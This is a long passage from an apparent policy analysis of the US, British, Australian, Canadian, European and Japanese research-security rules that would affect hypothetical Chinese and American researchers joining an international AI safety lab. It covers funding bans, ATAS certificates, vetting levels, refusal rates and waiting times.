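In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 to restore the programme under a new name, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A year later the House Appropriations Committee tried again, voting 34 to 28 for a spending package that would have required the Justice Department to re-establish an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence, as NextShark reports. Congressional Democrats Judy Chu and Mazie Hirono wrote to the committees' leaders to object. House lawmakers withdrew the language in January 2026 (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*).

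This should only partly reassure an American considering a post at the lab, because Sessions created the programme without a new law and another attorney general could do the same. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge a false statement or wire fraud, so an administration elected in 2028 could prosecute someone over a form signed in 2027.

Congress can also put pressure on individual scientists. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes letters that two committee chairmen sent to NASA and the FBI in February 2026. The chairmen alleged that a Stanford professor had done NASA-funded research with a colleague at a Chinese university while holding a post at a research centre in China's nuclear weapons complex. They also said that 31 of the professor's roughly 58 papers acknowledging Energy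 Department support had co-authors at that centre. A committee could easily compile a similar count for any scientist with many Chinese co-authors.

### Disclosure and foreign talent programmes

American funders have made their disclosure rules much clearer since Chen applied for his grant in 2017. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, required agencies to collect more information about foreign ties, and the Biden administration kept that policy. Applicants to the main agencies now list their positions and research support, foreign and domestic, and certify that the list is complete. The list must include unpaid titles at foreign universities.

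Since 2 December 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, has also required teams to submit proof of research security training with their proposals (NSF, 2025). Clearer forms protect honest applicants from arguments about what they should have disclosed. They also make omissions easier to prosecute, because Chen's defence that nobody had asked would rarely work now.

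The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of a "malign foreign talent recruitment programme" from working on federal research awards, even if they disclose their membership. Lead researchers on NSF awards made since 20 May 2024 must certify every year that they are not members, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*.

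The law's definition has two parts, and a programme must meet both. First, it must offer the researcher something of value, such as pay or a title, in return for at least one of nine listed things. These include passing on intellectual property without permission, recruiting others, hiding the arrangement from an American employer, taking on commitments that conflict with a federal award and accepting a contract that is almost impossible to end. Second, the sponsor must be a "foreign country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an organisation based in one, or a university or programme on a Pentagon list.

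A lab in Switzerland with an ordinary employment contract should pass this test even if China pays part of the budget, though a hostile investigator might argue that China was a sponsor. A lab in Shanghai would clearly meet the sponsorship condition, so the result would depend on the contract. A full-time post there would probably conflict with an active American grant. The lab's founders could reduce the risk by writing a standard contract that lets staff resign freely, requires them to disclose the job and does not oblige them to recruit others. They could also ask the American funding agencies to approve the contract in advance.

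A mistake can be costly even if no one is criminally charged. Under the False Claims Act, the government or a whistleblower can sue for three times the loss when an institution makes false statements to obtain federal money. Stanford paid $1.9 million in 2023 to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose its staff's foreign support. Because universities carry much of this liability, a cautious one may refuse a researcher leave to work at the lab even when the law allows it.

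### Bans on funded work with Chinese institutions

Since 1985, American policy has been to leave "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work that scientists intend to publish, as free of restrictions as possible. The new funding rules restrict some of this research based on who the partner is.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, says that from fiscal 2026 it may not pay for fundamental research that involves collaboration with any institution on its Section 1286 list of foreign bodies it accuses of improperly acquiring technology. Northwestern University's *Department of War issues updated risk matrix for fundamental research* (2026) quotes a further document that extends the ban to employees of listed bodies and to the use of their equipment. The relevant lists include the department's register of Chinese military companies, which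 names Alibaba and Baidu.

The Department of War treats joint papers more leniently, stating that co-authorship alone is not sufficient cause to deny funding. But it has also ordered certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations and end the problematic ones. The department said those that did not report by 31 August 2026 risked losing eligibility for future federal research money.

NSF announced a similar ban on 8 July 2026. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes it as a move away from case-by-case approval. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* sets out two main restrictions on the senior people named in a grant:

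- They may not collaborate with a restricted body, or with any of its employees, on research that the grant pays for.
- They may not hold a post at a restricted body or take research support from it while the grant lasts, even for unrelated work.

NSF planned to introduce the ban during fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* (2026) urges grant holders to review their staff's affiliations and outside activities, partly because of the False Claims Act.

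SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* quotes Science magazine as reporting that the ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions. That seems too strong for AI, because the Chinese medical site DXY found no listing for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang as whole universities, and these are among China's most important centres of AI research. It is also unclear what counts as collaboration. The Chinese news site Guancha, retelling the Science report, notes that universities wanted NSF to say whether the term includes conversations at conferences or joint authorship of work done separately.

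Hu Dingkun objects that NSF is using the lists for something they were not designed to do. The Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, controls exports and does not cover published research, while the Pentagon's company list concerns military purchasing. The University of California, San Francisco also reminds its researchers that the lists have different purposes and legal effects. These differences are a good reason to think a funder can learn little from a listing about the risk of a joint paper on AI testing. They do not make the ban unlawful, because a funder can attach conditions that go beyond export law.

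### The Wolf Amendment and multilateral work

The Wolf Amendment, the oldest of these funding bars, is a useful precedent for a lab's founders. Named after Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman at the time, it has been renewed by Congress in NASA's spending laws since 2011. Section 526 of the House's spending bill for fiscal 2027 repeats its wording, which bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

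An activity can still go ahead if Congress authorises it in a later law, or if NASA consults the FBI and sends Congress a certification at least 30 days in advance. NASA must certify that the activity carries no risk of passing on technology or data with security or economic implications, and that NASA staff will not knowingly deal with officials directly involved in human rights violations. NASA used certification in 2023 so that researchers with its funding could apply to study Moon samples that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back.

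Officials have sometimes applied the law too broadly. In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center turned away Chinese citizens who wanted to attend a conference on planets outside the solar system. Several astronomers announced a boycott, and Wolf, the law's sponsor, wrote that it restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and did not bar individuals from a multilateral meeting. NASA then reversed the decision.

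If Congress imposed the same clause on the agency paying the American share of an AI safety lab, the word "bilaterally" means it would block a lab that the United States and China ran alone, but probably not one with ten member governments. The founders could ask Congress to authorise American participation in the lab by name, which would remove the remaining doubt.

The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would close this opening. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026), it would bar federal funds from supporting any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration" with a covered foreign country or entity, including a foreign adversary. A grant could not then pay for an American's work at a lab that China had joined, even if the lab had many other members. A direct government contribution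 under a treaty might fall outside the rule, which concerns grants and similar awards.

Physicists have raised the same problem about their own field. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson particle at CERN in 2012 thinks the proposed OMB rule would have stifled that work. The proposal had drawn nearly 500,000 public comments by July. It was still a proposal on 7 December, according to *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026).

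### Bills before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Protecting American Research and Talent Act* (S. 2755, 2025; House companion H.R. 5253) would stop federal agencies from giving universities grants specifically for fundamental research in collaboration with a "covered entity". The term includes the Seven Sons, every university in China's Double First-Class programme for developing leading institutions, and any foreigner with a degree from one of them. A Chinese citizen who graduated from Peking University twenty years ago and now teaches in Toronto would be a covered entity.

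The bill's definition of collaboration also covers sharing data or know-how and putting someone on an advisory board. Agencies could grant waivers in the interest of national security, but only to universities where foreigners make up less than 15 per cent of students and less than 5 per cent of those foreigners come from countries of concern. Most leading American research universities would not qualify for a waiver.

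Both versions were still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2755 (119th) Bill Overview* and its page on H.R. 5253. If they have not become law when the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Research Act* (2025) came closer to passing. It would have denied research awards to applicants if they or their collaborators had ties to a "hostile foreign entity". The American Institute of Physics reports that applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Because the bill covered past ties, a researcher could have lost funding over work that was legal and fully disclosed at the time.

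Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that American universities had become a pipeline for China's military ambitions. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the measure, and negotiators removed it from the annual defence act in December 2025, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). AIP reports that the negotiators also dropped a three-year bar on lead defence researchers working with foreign entities of concern.

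Moolenaar returned in May 2026 with the U.S. Congress' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, which would bar using any federal research award to collaborate with bodies on the government's restricted lists. He said in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar unveils legislation to protect taxpayer funded research from China* (2026) that it would turn the administration's executive actions into law. Passing it would mainly make those bans harder for a later president to remove.

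### What D risks

D, the China-born American with federal grants, can probably take the post safely if the lab is in an allied country and no listed Chinese institution employs or pays D. Before accepting, D should get the university's written approval and list the lab on every funding form. D will also need to report foreign bank accounts to the Treasury if they hold more than $10,000 in total, since prosecutors charged both Chen and Lieber over foreign accounts. D should decline any honorary title from a Chinese university, because it would add little to D's career and could lead to the loss of a grant.

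Joint research with colleagues at the lab is a harder problem. The table shows whether D could use American grant money for joint research with A, B or C, assuming that A and B keep their jobs in China while on leave.

| Rule | Status | A, company engineer | B, Beijing professor | C, postdoc with a Harbin degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban | In force | No, if the company is listed | Yes, unless the university is listed | Yes |
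| NSF ban | Planned for fiscal 2027 | No, if the company is listed | Yes, unless the university is listed | Yes |
| White House budget office rule | Proposed | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Protecting American Research and Talent Act | In committee in June 2026 | No, if the company is listed | No, at most leading universities | No |

The bans that agencies have adopted or announced depend on a scientist's current employer, so C is an acceptable partner under them. The bill would rule C out because of C's first degree alone. A could become an acceptable partner under the agency bans by resigning from the company, but that would make it harder for A to leave China with Beijing's consent.

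D's simplest protection is to take unpaid leave and use only the lab's money for the lab's work. This would satisfy the rules on what a grant may pay for. But if the lab were in China and a listed university hosted it, NSF's separate ban on posts at restricted bodies would still apply, and D would have to give up any NSF grant before taking the post. Either way, D would have to explain the leave to later funders, some of whom might hold the post against D even though no rule required it.

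Prosecution is much less likely than losing a grant or a job. It is also more likely to follow a lie than an honest disclosure, though Chen's case shows that honest scientists can be prosecuted too. The lab could promise to pay for a lawyer if investigators question D about work there, since D cannot count on a university to pay, as MIT did for Chen. The lab should also record which projects D worked on, with whom, and who paid.

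An American engineer from a private AI company would face fewer of these restrictions than D, because the funding bans apply only to people who use federal research money. The lab may therefore find it easier to hire Americans from industry than from universities, although AI companies will have their own secrets to protect.

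## Security screening in Britain and other US allies

C's first degree from Harbin Institute of Technology would probably rule out an American J visa, but it does not automatically rule out a research job in Britain. The British government publishes no list of suspect universities. It requires researchers of most nationalities to get clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) before they work on a sensitive subject, and officials judge each application separately. Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states also worry about technology reaching China, but they check different things, so a researcher who passes easily in one country could wait a year in another.

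### Who needs an ATAS certificate

Britain's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), has run ATAS since November 2007. The scheme was created to stop foreign students from learning skills that could help a state build weapons of mass destruction, and it now covers advanced conventional weapons too. Employed and visiting researchers have also needed an ATAS certificate since 21 May 2021, according to the University of Manchester's *Working with staff members (postdoctoral researchers or visiting researchers)*. The certificate is free and separate from the visa, which the Home Office decides.

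The first test is nationality. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts citizens of 38 countries: the 27 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. An Indian or Brazilian researcher therefore fills in the same form as a Chinese one, while D, the China-born American, is exempt.

The FCDO's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, also exempts people with indefinite leave to remain in Britain, and dual nationals whose British visa is linked to a valid passport from an exempt country. The second exemption is of little use to Chinese citizens, because China does not recognise dual nationality, but a former Chinese citizen who has become Canadian needs no certificate.

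### Whether AI safety research counts

ATAS covers research in AI, which has its own subject code, listed alongside computer science, software engineering and mathematics. The rules do not exempt research that aims to make AI safer. The University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* tells staff to identify every code that a project touches, and gives medical research involving AI as an example. A team testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would then have to consider the biology codes as well as the AI code. That project is also close to the scheme's original purpose, so it may receive closer scrutiny than a study of biased answers.

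A taught master's degree requires an ATAS certificate only in seven subjects, such as materials science and aerospace engineering, none of them in computing. A Chinese student can therefore take a taught master's in AI at a British university without a certificate, but needs one for a doctorate.

Having a job in AI research is not enough to bring someone under the scheme. A foreigner applying for a work visa needs a certificate only if all of these conditions hold:

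1. The visa is one that requires a sponsoring employer, such as the Skilled Worker visa.
2. The employer also has a licence to sponsor foreign students.
3. The job falls under one of 21 official occupation codes.
4. The job includes research at doctoral level or above in a listed subject.

The second condition matters most for an international lab. Universities sponsor students, so a lab inside a university would need ATAS certificates for its Chinese staff. A standalone lab with no students would not need a student licence, so its staff could work without certificates. This difference probably reflects the scheme's origins in student visas. It has little to do with risk, since the same person could test the same model in either place.

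A lab in Britain could stay outside ATAS by leaving student sponsorship to a partner university, but it should not rely on this for long. Ministers can change the immigration rules fairly quickly, and a new lab with many Chinese and American researchers would draw their attention to the gap.

The occupation codes leave another gap because they cover research managers, university teachers and "other researchers", but not programmers or other IT professionals. An engineer who builds testing software may therefore need no certificate, even at a university. But the employer has to choose the code that fits the actual work, and many people at a safety lab both write software and do research.

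Some people can avoid ATAS through their choice of visa. FCDO gives the example of a researcher employed on a Global Talent visa, who does not need a certificate for the job. The visa is for people whom an approved body recognises as leaders or potential leaders in their field. The exemption is odd from a security point of view, because the strongest researchers can learn the most from a sensitive project. Britain presumably accepts the risk because it is competing for them.

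People who are exempt from immigration control are also exempt from ATAS. Britain gives that status to some staff of international organisations, so the founders of a treaty-based lab could ask for it for their staff, much as they could seek the treaty exemption from Proclamation 10043. An academic coming for a short visit can get a visitor visa before applying for ATAS clearance, but cannot start research in a listed subject at a university until the certificate arrives.

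### The application and the assessment

Researchers apply online after agreeing a research statement with their employer, but do not need a final contract. They must list their past studies, current and previous jobs, all published papers, project lead and funding source. They must also explain any gap in employment, why they want to do this research and what they hope to do later. Two referees must be available, one normally from the applicant's home country.

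Choosing a home referee could be awkward for C, because a former teacher at Harbin would know C best but would also remind officials of the degree. Leaving out the degree would be much worse. The FCDO checks the form against academic and official records, and it refuses applications for false information if the applicant cannot explain an inconsistency.

The fullest public account of how officials reach a decision comes from a freedom of information case. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears such appeals in Britain, took evidence from the deputy head of the FCDO department then responsible for ATAS, who described two risks. "Technology risk" is how far the work would teach the applicant something useful to a weapons programme. "Background risk" concerns the applicant, including their nationality and any international measures against their country. A Denials Committee considered the harder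 cases.

That evidence is more than a decade old and was about students and weapons of mass destruction, but the two risks are a sensible guide to what a lab can still influence. Although the lab cannot change C's background, it can write a narrow and accurate research statement, so that officials do not have to imagine the most dangerous work an "AI testing" post might involve.

A narrow statement causes problems later, because a researcher needs a new certificate if the employer, the job title or the content of the project changes. Otherwise the certificate normally lasts as long as the research does, provided the visa stays valid. A lab that moves people between teams every few months would have to keep sending its Chinese staff back to the FCDO for new certificates, while their American colleagues could change projects freely.

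### How often FCDO refuses

HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives separate figures for students and researchers. The table also includes figures from HM Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2023* and the early figures that the First-tier Tribunal recorded. The refusal rate is refusals divided by all decisions.

| Period | Group | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate |
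|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 to March 2010 | Students | 21,870 | 193 | 0.9% |
| 2023 | Students | 27,595 | 1,237 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | Researchers | 5,250 | 446 | 7.8% |
| 2023 | All | 32,845 | 1,683 | 4.9% |
| 2025 | Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| 2025 | All | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

The government had earlier given a refusal rate of roughly 2 per cent. The actual rate was much higher by 2023, and the earlier figure was never a good guide for a lab, because researchers are refused more often than students. At the 2025 rate, a lab that put forward 20 researchers should expect one or two to be refused. The figures count decisions rather than people, so someone refused twice in a year is counted twice.

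The number of refusals also excludes some failed attempts. A minister told Parliament that FCDO had received about 35,000 applications in 2025, but the annual report records only 29,713 decisions. Some of the other 5,000 or so applications were presumably still pending at the end of the year. Others will have been withdrawn, perhaps because a job had gone to someone else.

Nobody outside the government knows the refusal rate for Chinese citizens. In 2010 a London law centre asked for refusals by nationality and subject, and the government declined. It argued that a breakdown could reveal which countries and institutions it suspected and which courses were worth targeting. The First-tier Tribunal agreed that national security justified the secrecy.

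Ministers have since given a different reason for not publishing decisions by country. In a written answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records, they describe ATAS as "country-agnostic". This is hard to accept because the rules exempt 38 nationalities and officials have said that they weigh nationality. The older argument about revealing suspicions is better, although it applies more to a breakdown by university or course than to a single total for China.

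The little public evidence available suggests that Chinese researchers do worse than average. *UK higher education and China* (Salmon 2022) cites freedom of information requests to universities, which found that at least 60 academics, more than half of them from China, had left Britain in the previous year after ATAS vetting raised security concerns. But most of the people vetted come from China and India, according to Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays*, so a large Chinese share of the departures does not by itself show stricter treatment.

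If Chinese citizens received half of the decisions on researchers in 2025, FCDO refused at most about 15 per cent of them, which assumes that every refusal went to a Chinese citizen. The maximum would be higher if their share of decisions was smaller, but on any plausible assumption most Chinese researchers who apply get a certificate. Applicants with a degree from one of the Seven Sons could still be refused much more often than the average Chinese applicant.

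### What a refused applicant can do

An applicant who fails must wait 90 days before trying again for the same research at the same institution, but can apply at once for a different research area or to a different institution. So if FCDO turns C down for the team that tests unreleased models, C could apply the next day to study the reliability of published tests, provided that work falls under a different subject code.

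Applicants can also appeal by emailing the ATAS team. At the time of the tribunal case, there was no statutory right of appeal. Someone who had not made the original decision reviewed it internally, and the applicant could then ask a court to review it. Applicants who do not know why officials were worried will find it hard to answer those concerns, so a new application for less sensitive work will often have a better chance of success.

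The lab could not get round a refusal by letting the person start work from abroad. Manchester forbids anyone without a certificate from working remotely, even while an appeal is pending. The rule is sensible, since a researcher abroad could learn much the same things over a video call.

### How long it takes

In its guidance, FCDO advises applicants to expect to wait at least 30 working days (six weeks), and longer for complex cases. Ministers treat the same number as a target, which FCDO nearly always meets. According to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), only 670 (2 per cent) of the 33,945 applications received between 1 January and 13 November 2025 had taken more than 30 working days.

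In a parliamentary debate in January 2026, Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, described waits there of up to six months (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A tenth of the university's ATAS students had missed their intended start dates. Other leading universities had told her that some researchers gave up and went to other countries, and that large companies had left joint projects because of the delays. The minister, Seema Malhotra, repeated that the FCDO processed about 98 per cent of applications on time.

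Both accounts can be true. FCDO counts an application that takes six weeks as on time, but the wait can still make a student late, because St Andrews makes no formal offer until the certificate arrives and the student cannot apply for a visa without that offer. The 2 per cent figure also slightly understates the share of late applications, because those that arrived after early October had not been waiting 30 working days by 13 November and so could not yet count as late.

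The average may also be a poor guide for a lab's recruits. Malhotra said that complex or high-risk cases need additional checks, some of which FCDO does not control. Many people with technical jobs in China or degrees from military-linked universities are likely to fall into this group. The share of researchers who waited too long must be below about one in seven, which is what it would have been if all 670 late cases had been researchers. The lab should still allow six months for someone like C.

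The service has improved since the scheme expanded to cover researchers. Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’* (2023) reports a survey of 1,450 students and staff by the Russell Group, which represents leading British universities. Student applications were taking 53 working days on average, and just over half took more than 30. People who had faced delays may have been more likely to respond, but that can hardly explain the whole difference from 2 per cent.

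Renewals can keep people from leaving Britain. Chamberlain told MPs about a Syrian academic at St Andrews whose father died during the academic's visa renewal and ATAS checks. The Home Office said leaving the country would mean starting both applications again, and the academic missed the funeral. When Chamberlain's office rang FCDO's helpline, the person who answered had not heard of ATAS. FCDO finished the checks within 14 days once the case reached the right team. The lab could avoid some of this by asking for a certificate and visa that cover the whole two-year post.

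### The argument that ATAS is too lax

The Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank with hawkish views on China, criticised ATAS in a report from about 2020 for letting too many people through. The report looked at 33 British universities and seven subjects that ATAS treats as especially sensitive, and found 852 researchers with ties to Chinese universities listed in ASPI's database of defence links. Of these, 377 had ties to universities rated "very high" risk, and 151 had ties to the Seven Sons.

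The report accused none of the 852 of wrongdoing. It complained that the United States would have barred many of them, while Britain had not asked them basic questions. The form did not ask about military ties, political affiliations or any agreement to share information with a foreign government, and officials could not interview applicants about their answers. The society wanted the Home Office to take over ATAS and the National Crime Agency to take over enforcement.

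Some of this criticism is fair. An interview costs little compared with a research post, and it would let an honest applicant clear up a misunderstanding. A question about military ties is less likely to catch a spy, who would lie, but the lie would give the government a simple reason to cancel the clearance later.

The count is weak evidence that the scheme failed. It shows that people with certain degrees were studying certain subjects, as one would expect when officials judge applicants individually. To show that officials had judged badly, the society would have needed cases in which someone passed on sensitive knowledge. Instead, it cited the lack of British prosecutions, which could mean that nobody was looking or that there was little to find.

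ATAS has become stricter since then. It now covers employed researchers, and it refuses students at more than four times the rate it did in the early years. A critic could still object that the most capable people can avoid the checks altogether through the Global Talent visa or the standalone lab.

### Jobs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its permanent staff are civil servants. The Civil Service nationality rules normally limit these jobs to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, and to some Europeans and Turks with particular residence rights. Neither Chinese nor American citizens qualify under these rules.

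However, a 1955 law lets a minister approve a foreigner who has exceptional qualifications, or when no suitable British candidate is available for the job. The institute has stated in job adverts that it may be able to hire people of any nationality, and has encouraged applicants who fall outside the standard rules to apply anyway. So nationality alone does not necessarily rule out an application from C.

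Vetting is the harder part. Everyone the institute appoints must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and criminal convictions. According to its adverts, the institute also strongly prefers people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, and some posts need a higher clearance. Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for about three years for the Counter-Terrorist Check, five years for Security Check clearance, which is the next main level, and ten years for Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to top secret material.

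These residence periods exist because British officials find it hard to check someone's life abroad. They affect a newly arrived American as well as a Chinese citizen, although Britain can ask the US government for help with the American. C would probably fail the residence test unless C's current postdoc is in Britain. A Chinese citizen who had lived in London for ten years would meet it, but a vetting officer could still worry about the applicant's relatives in China.

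ATAS probably adds no screening at the institute, since a government department has no reason to sponsor foreign students. The institute can therefore hire a Chinese citizen without the ATAS certificate that Oxford would have to require, but its own checks are much more thorough.

The founders of an international lab should not copy these rules. The institute advises one government and handles that government's secrets, so it has good reason to favour people whom British officials can vet. If the international lab required a Counter-Terrorist Check for every job, it would lose most recruits from China and many Americans. It could instead require British clearance only for projects that use British government secrets, and keep those projects small.

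### Australia's waiting times

Australia has no separate certificate. Since April 2024, its visa officers have been able to refuse anyone who presents an "unreasonable risk of unwanted transfer of critical technology", under Public Interest Criterion 4003B. The government's list of critical technologies includes AI. Sun, Collinson and colleagues (2026), at the University of Technology Sydney, note that Australia has not banned people from particular institutions, so in principle C's degree is only one of several facts a visa officer would consider.

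In October 2025 the Australia-China Relations Institute published a survey of 371 Chinese citizens who had applied for visas to do postgraduate study or research in Australia. Only 21 per cent had received a visa, 78 per cent were still waiting, and one person reported a refusal. Those with a visa had waited a median of six months, and about one in six of them had waited more than a year. Those still waiting had also waited a median of six months so far. Waits were longer in engineering and technology.

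These waits are not typical of all Chinese applicants, because people stuck in the queue had more reason to fill in a survey about visas, and an applicant approved in four weeks may never have heard of it. The single refusal is even less informative, because most respondents had no decision yet. The survey does show that hundreds of Chinese researchers were waiting far longer than most ATAS applicants.

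Official figures suggest that the delays have not stopped Chinese postgraduate researchers from coming to Australia. Chinese citizens received 2,337 postgraduate research visas in 2024-25, up from 1,495 in 2017-18, and their share of the total rose from 23 to 28 per cent. The figures are not broken down by subject, so numbers in sensitive fields such as AI could still have fallen.

For a two-year post, a long wait can be as damaging as a refusal. In the survey, 84 per cent said visa timing had significantly affected their plans, most often by delaying their start. Sun and colleagues also interviewed 24 applicants, who described missed chances of promotion, family strain and the stress of hearing nothing. Most accepted that a state may check people for security reasons, but they wanted to know how far their application had got. Officials could tell them that without revealing any intelligence.

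Applicants who are refused an Australian visa may never learn the evidence against them. In several court and tribunal cases about postgraduate visas, the government withheld the intelligence assessment behind the decision. Some of those applicants and their universities had described the research, which included drone navigation and biomedicine, as civilian. Even if a judge saw the assessment and was satisfied by it, the lab would not know whether to change the project or choose another candidate.

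### Canada's list of research organisations

Canada's policy, published in January 2024, is closer to the American approach because it names institutions. Its list of "named research organisations" initially had about 100 entries. Most were Chinese, including Harbin Institute of Technology, and the rest were Iranian or Russian. A second list covers sensitive technologies, including machine learning and other parts of AI.

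The federal research councils refuse a grant if the project aims to advance a technology on the second list and a researcher on it currently works for, or gets support from, an organisation on the first. The policy does not cover projects that merely use AI, so a researcher with such ties should still be able to get a grant to study how hospitals report AI incidents, but not to develop a better way to train models. Past ties do not count, so C's degree would not block a grant.

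Under Canada's policy, a researcher can become eligible to join a project by leaving a job at a listed university, whereas a graduate barred by Proclamation 10043 because of a degree has no such remedy. However, a researcher can resign on paper and stay close to former colleagues. The policy also covers only research that the federal councils fund, so a lab with its own money from several governments could ignore it unless its Canadian partners wanted to use a council grant.

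Canadian visa officers are less predictable. In December 2023 the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a study permit to Yuekang Li, a Chinese citizen who had been admitted to an engineering doctorate at the University of Waterloo. Li's first degree was from Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons. Although nobody had shown that Li was a spy, Chief Justice Paul Crampton accepted that the officer could reasonably fear that Beijing might later press Li to hand over information.

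C should worry more about the case than about the list. C and Li have similar first degrees, and a court has approved reasoning that could apply to almost any Chinese engineer. But C can point to years of work outside China, and an officer is free to decide differently on different facts.

### The Netherlands, Germany and Japan

The European Union leaves most security screening to its members. In May 2024 its governments adopted a recommendation on research security, which calls on universities and funders to assess risks without singling out any country by name. It is not binding, and members still differ widely.

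The Dutch government has proposed a system somewhat like ATAS. Its bill, put out for consultation in April 2025, would have an agency of the justice ministry screen researchers and master's students before they get access to sensitive technology. The government expected about 8,000 checks a year. The effect on AI safety researchers would depend on how narrowly the government defines the technology. If the definition covers only a few fields of AI with clear military uses, most safety researchers would not need screening, but those who test AI models for cyber attack skills or weapons knowledge might well need it.

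Germany has no equivalent national certificate. Consulates can ask the security agencies about a visa applicant, export law covers some transfers of knowledge, and universities make many of the other decisions themselves. In June 2023, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg stopped accepting researchers funded only by a China Scholarship Council scholarship because it was worried about the obligations these scholarships place on their holders. A lab could often solve that problem by paying the researcher a salary. But when each university sets its own rules, a candidate rejected by one can still be accepted by another.

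Since May 2022, institutions in Japan have needed a licence to share controlled technology with people considered to be under a foreign government's influence, even if those people live in Japan. The rule applies to people who still work for a foreign government or organisation, who get at least 25 per cent of their income from a foreign government, or who act on its instructions. Published knowledge and basic science are generally exempt.

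Of the invented researchers, B would probably fall under the Japanese rule because B is on paid leave from a public university in Beijing. A might too, if the company still employs A. C should not, because C has no Chinese employer or income. The rule is based on a person's possible current obligations, which are more relevant to the risk of a leak than where the person studied at eighteen. But it doesn't cover pressure on relatives, and a researcher might not admit to taking instructions.

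### Researcher C in six countries

The table shows how far each system screens by person, institution and field. It leaves out ordinary visa checks in Britain, Canada and Japan.

| Country | Person | Institution | Field | What officials can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (ATAS) | Nationality and background | No published list | Listed subjects, including AI | Research at a body that sponsors students |
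| Australia | Case by case | No ban on named institutions | Critical technology | The visa |
| Canada (grant policy) | No | Current ties to a listed organisation | Listed technologies, including AI | Federal grants |
| Netherlands (bill) | Background check | As part of that check | Sensitive technology | Access to the technology |
| Germany | Security checks on some visas | Some universities' own rules | Mainly through export law | The visa or the university's offer |
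| Japan | Foreign employment, income or instructions | Only as an employer or source of money | Controlled technology | Sharing the technology |

Britain offers C the most ways in. If the lab is independent and takes no students, C needs only a visa. If a university hosts it, C should try for a Global Talent visa, which would also avoid ATAS. If C lacks the record for that, applying for an ordinary work visa and an ATAS certificate still has a reasonable chance of success, though probably a lower one than the 93 per cent success rate for researchers seeking certificates in 2025. An ATAS exemption would not guarantee C access to every model, and a developer may be more nervous about someone the FCDO has never checked.

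Japan also looks promising, because C has no current tie to China that Japan's rule would catch. In Germany, the result would depend on the consulate and the host, and in the Netherlands it would depend heavily on the details of a law. Australia might well approve C eventually, but the lab would have to hold C's place open for six months or longer. In Canada, the visa officer would be the main obstacle, and once admitted, C could work on a federal grant immediately.

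In all of these countries, the lab can improve C's chances by starting C on older models, as it could with A and B. C could begin under a modest research statement and later apply to join the team that tests unreleased systems. In Britain, that move might require a new certificate, but by then C would have a record at the lab and a supervisor who could answer questions about it.

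## Russian, Iranian and North Korean scientists

C's main problem is a first degree and A's is an employer, but an Iranian who applies to a lab in the United States can be refused because of nationality alone. UN resolutions require every country to deny work permits to nearly all North Koreans. Most Russians can still get a work visa in the West, but some of their employers are under sanctions, and Russia has imprisoned several scientists for treason.

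| Home state | Main legal obstacle abroad | What triggers it | Whether emigrating helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | US Proclamation 10043 | Citizenship plus a link to a suspect institution | Not by itself, because past links count |
| Iran | US Proclamations 10949 and 10998 | Citizenship | Only with a second passport or a green card |
| Iran | US sanctions on services | Living in Iran | Yes |
| Russia | Sanctions on institutes | Working for a listed institute | Yes, after resigning |
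| North Korea | UN Security Council resolutions | Citizenship | Only with another nationality or protection as a refugee |

### The American entry ban on Iranians

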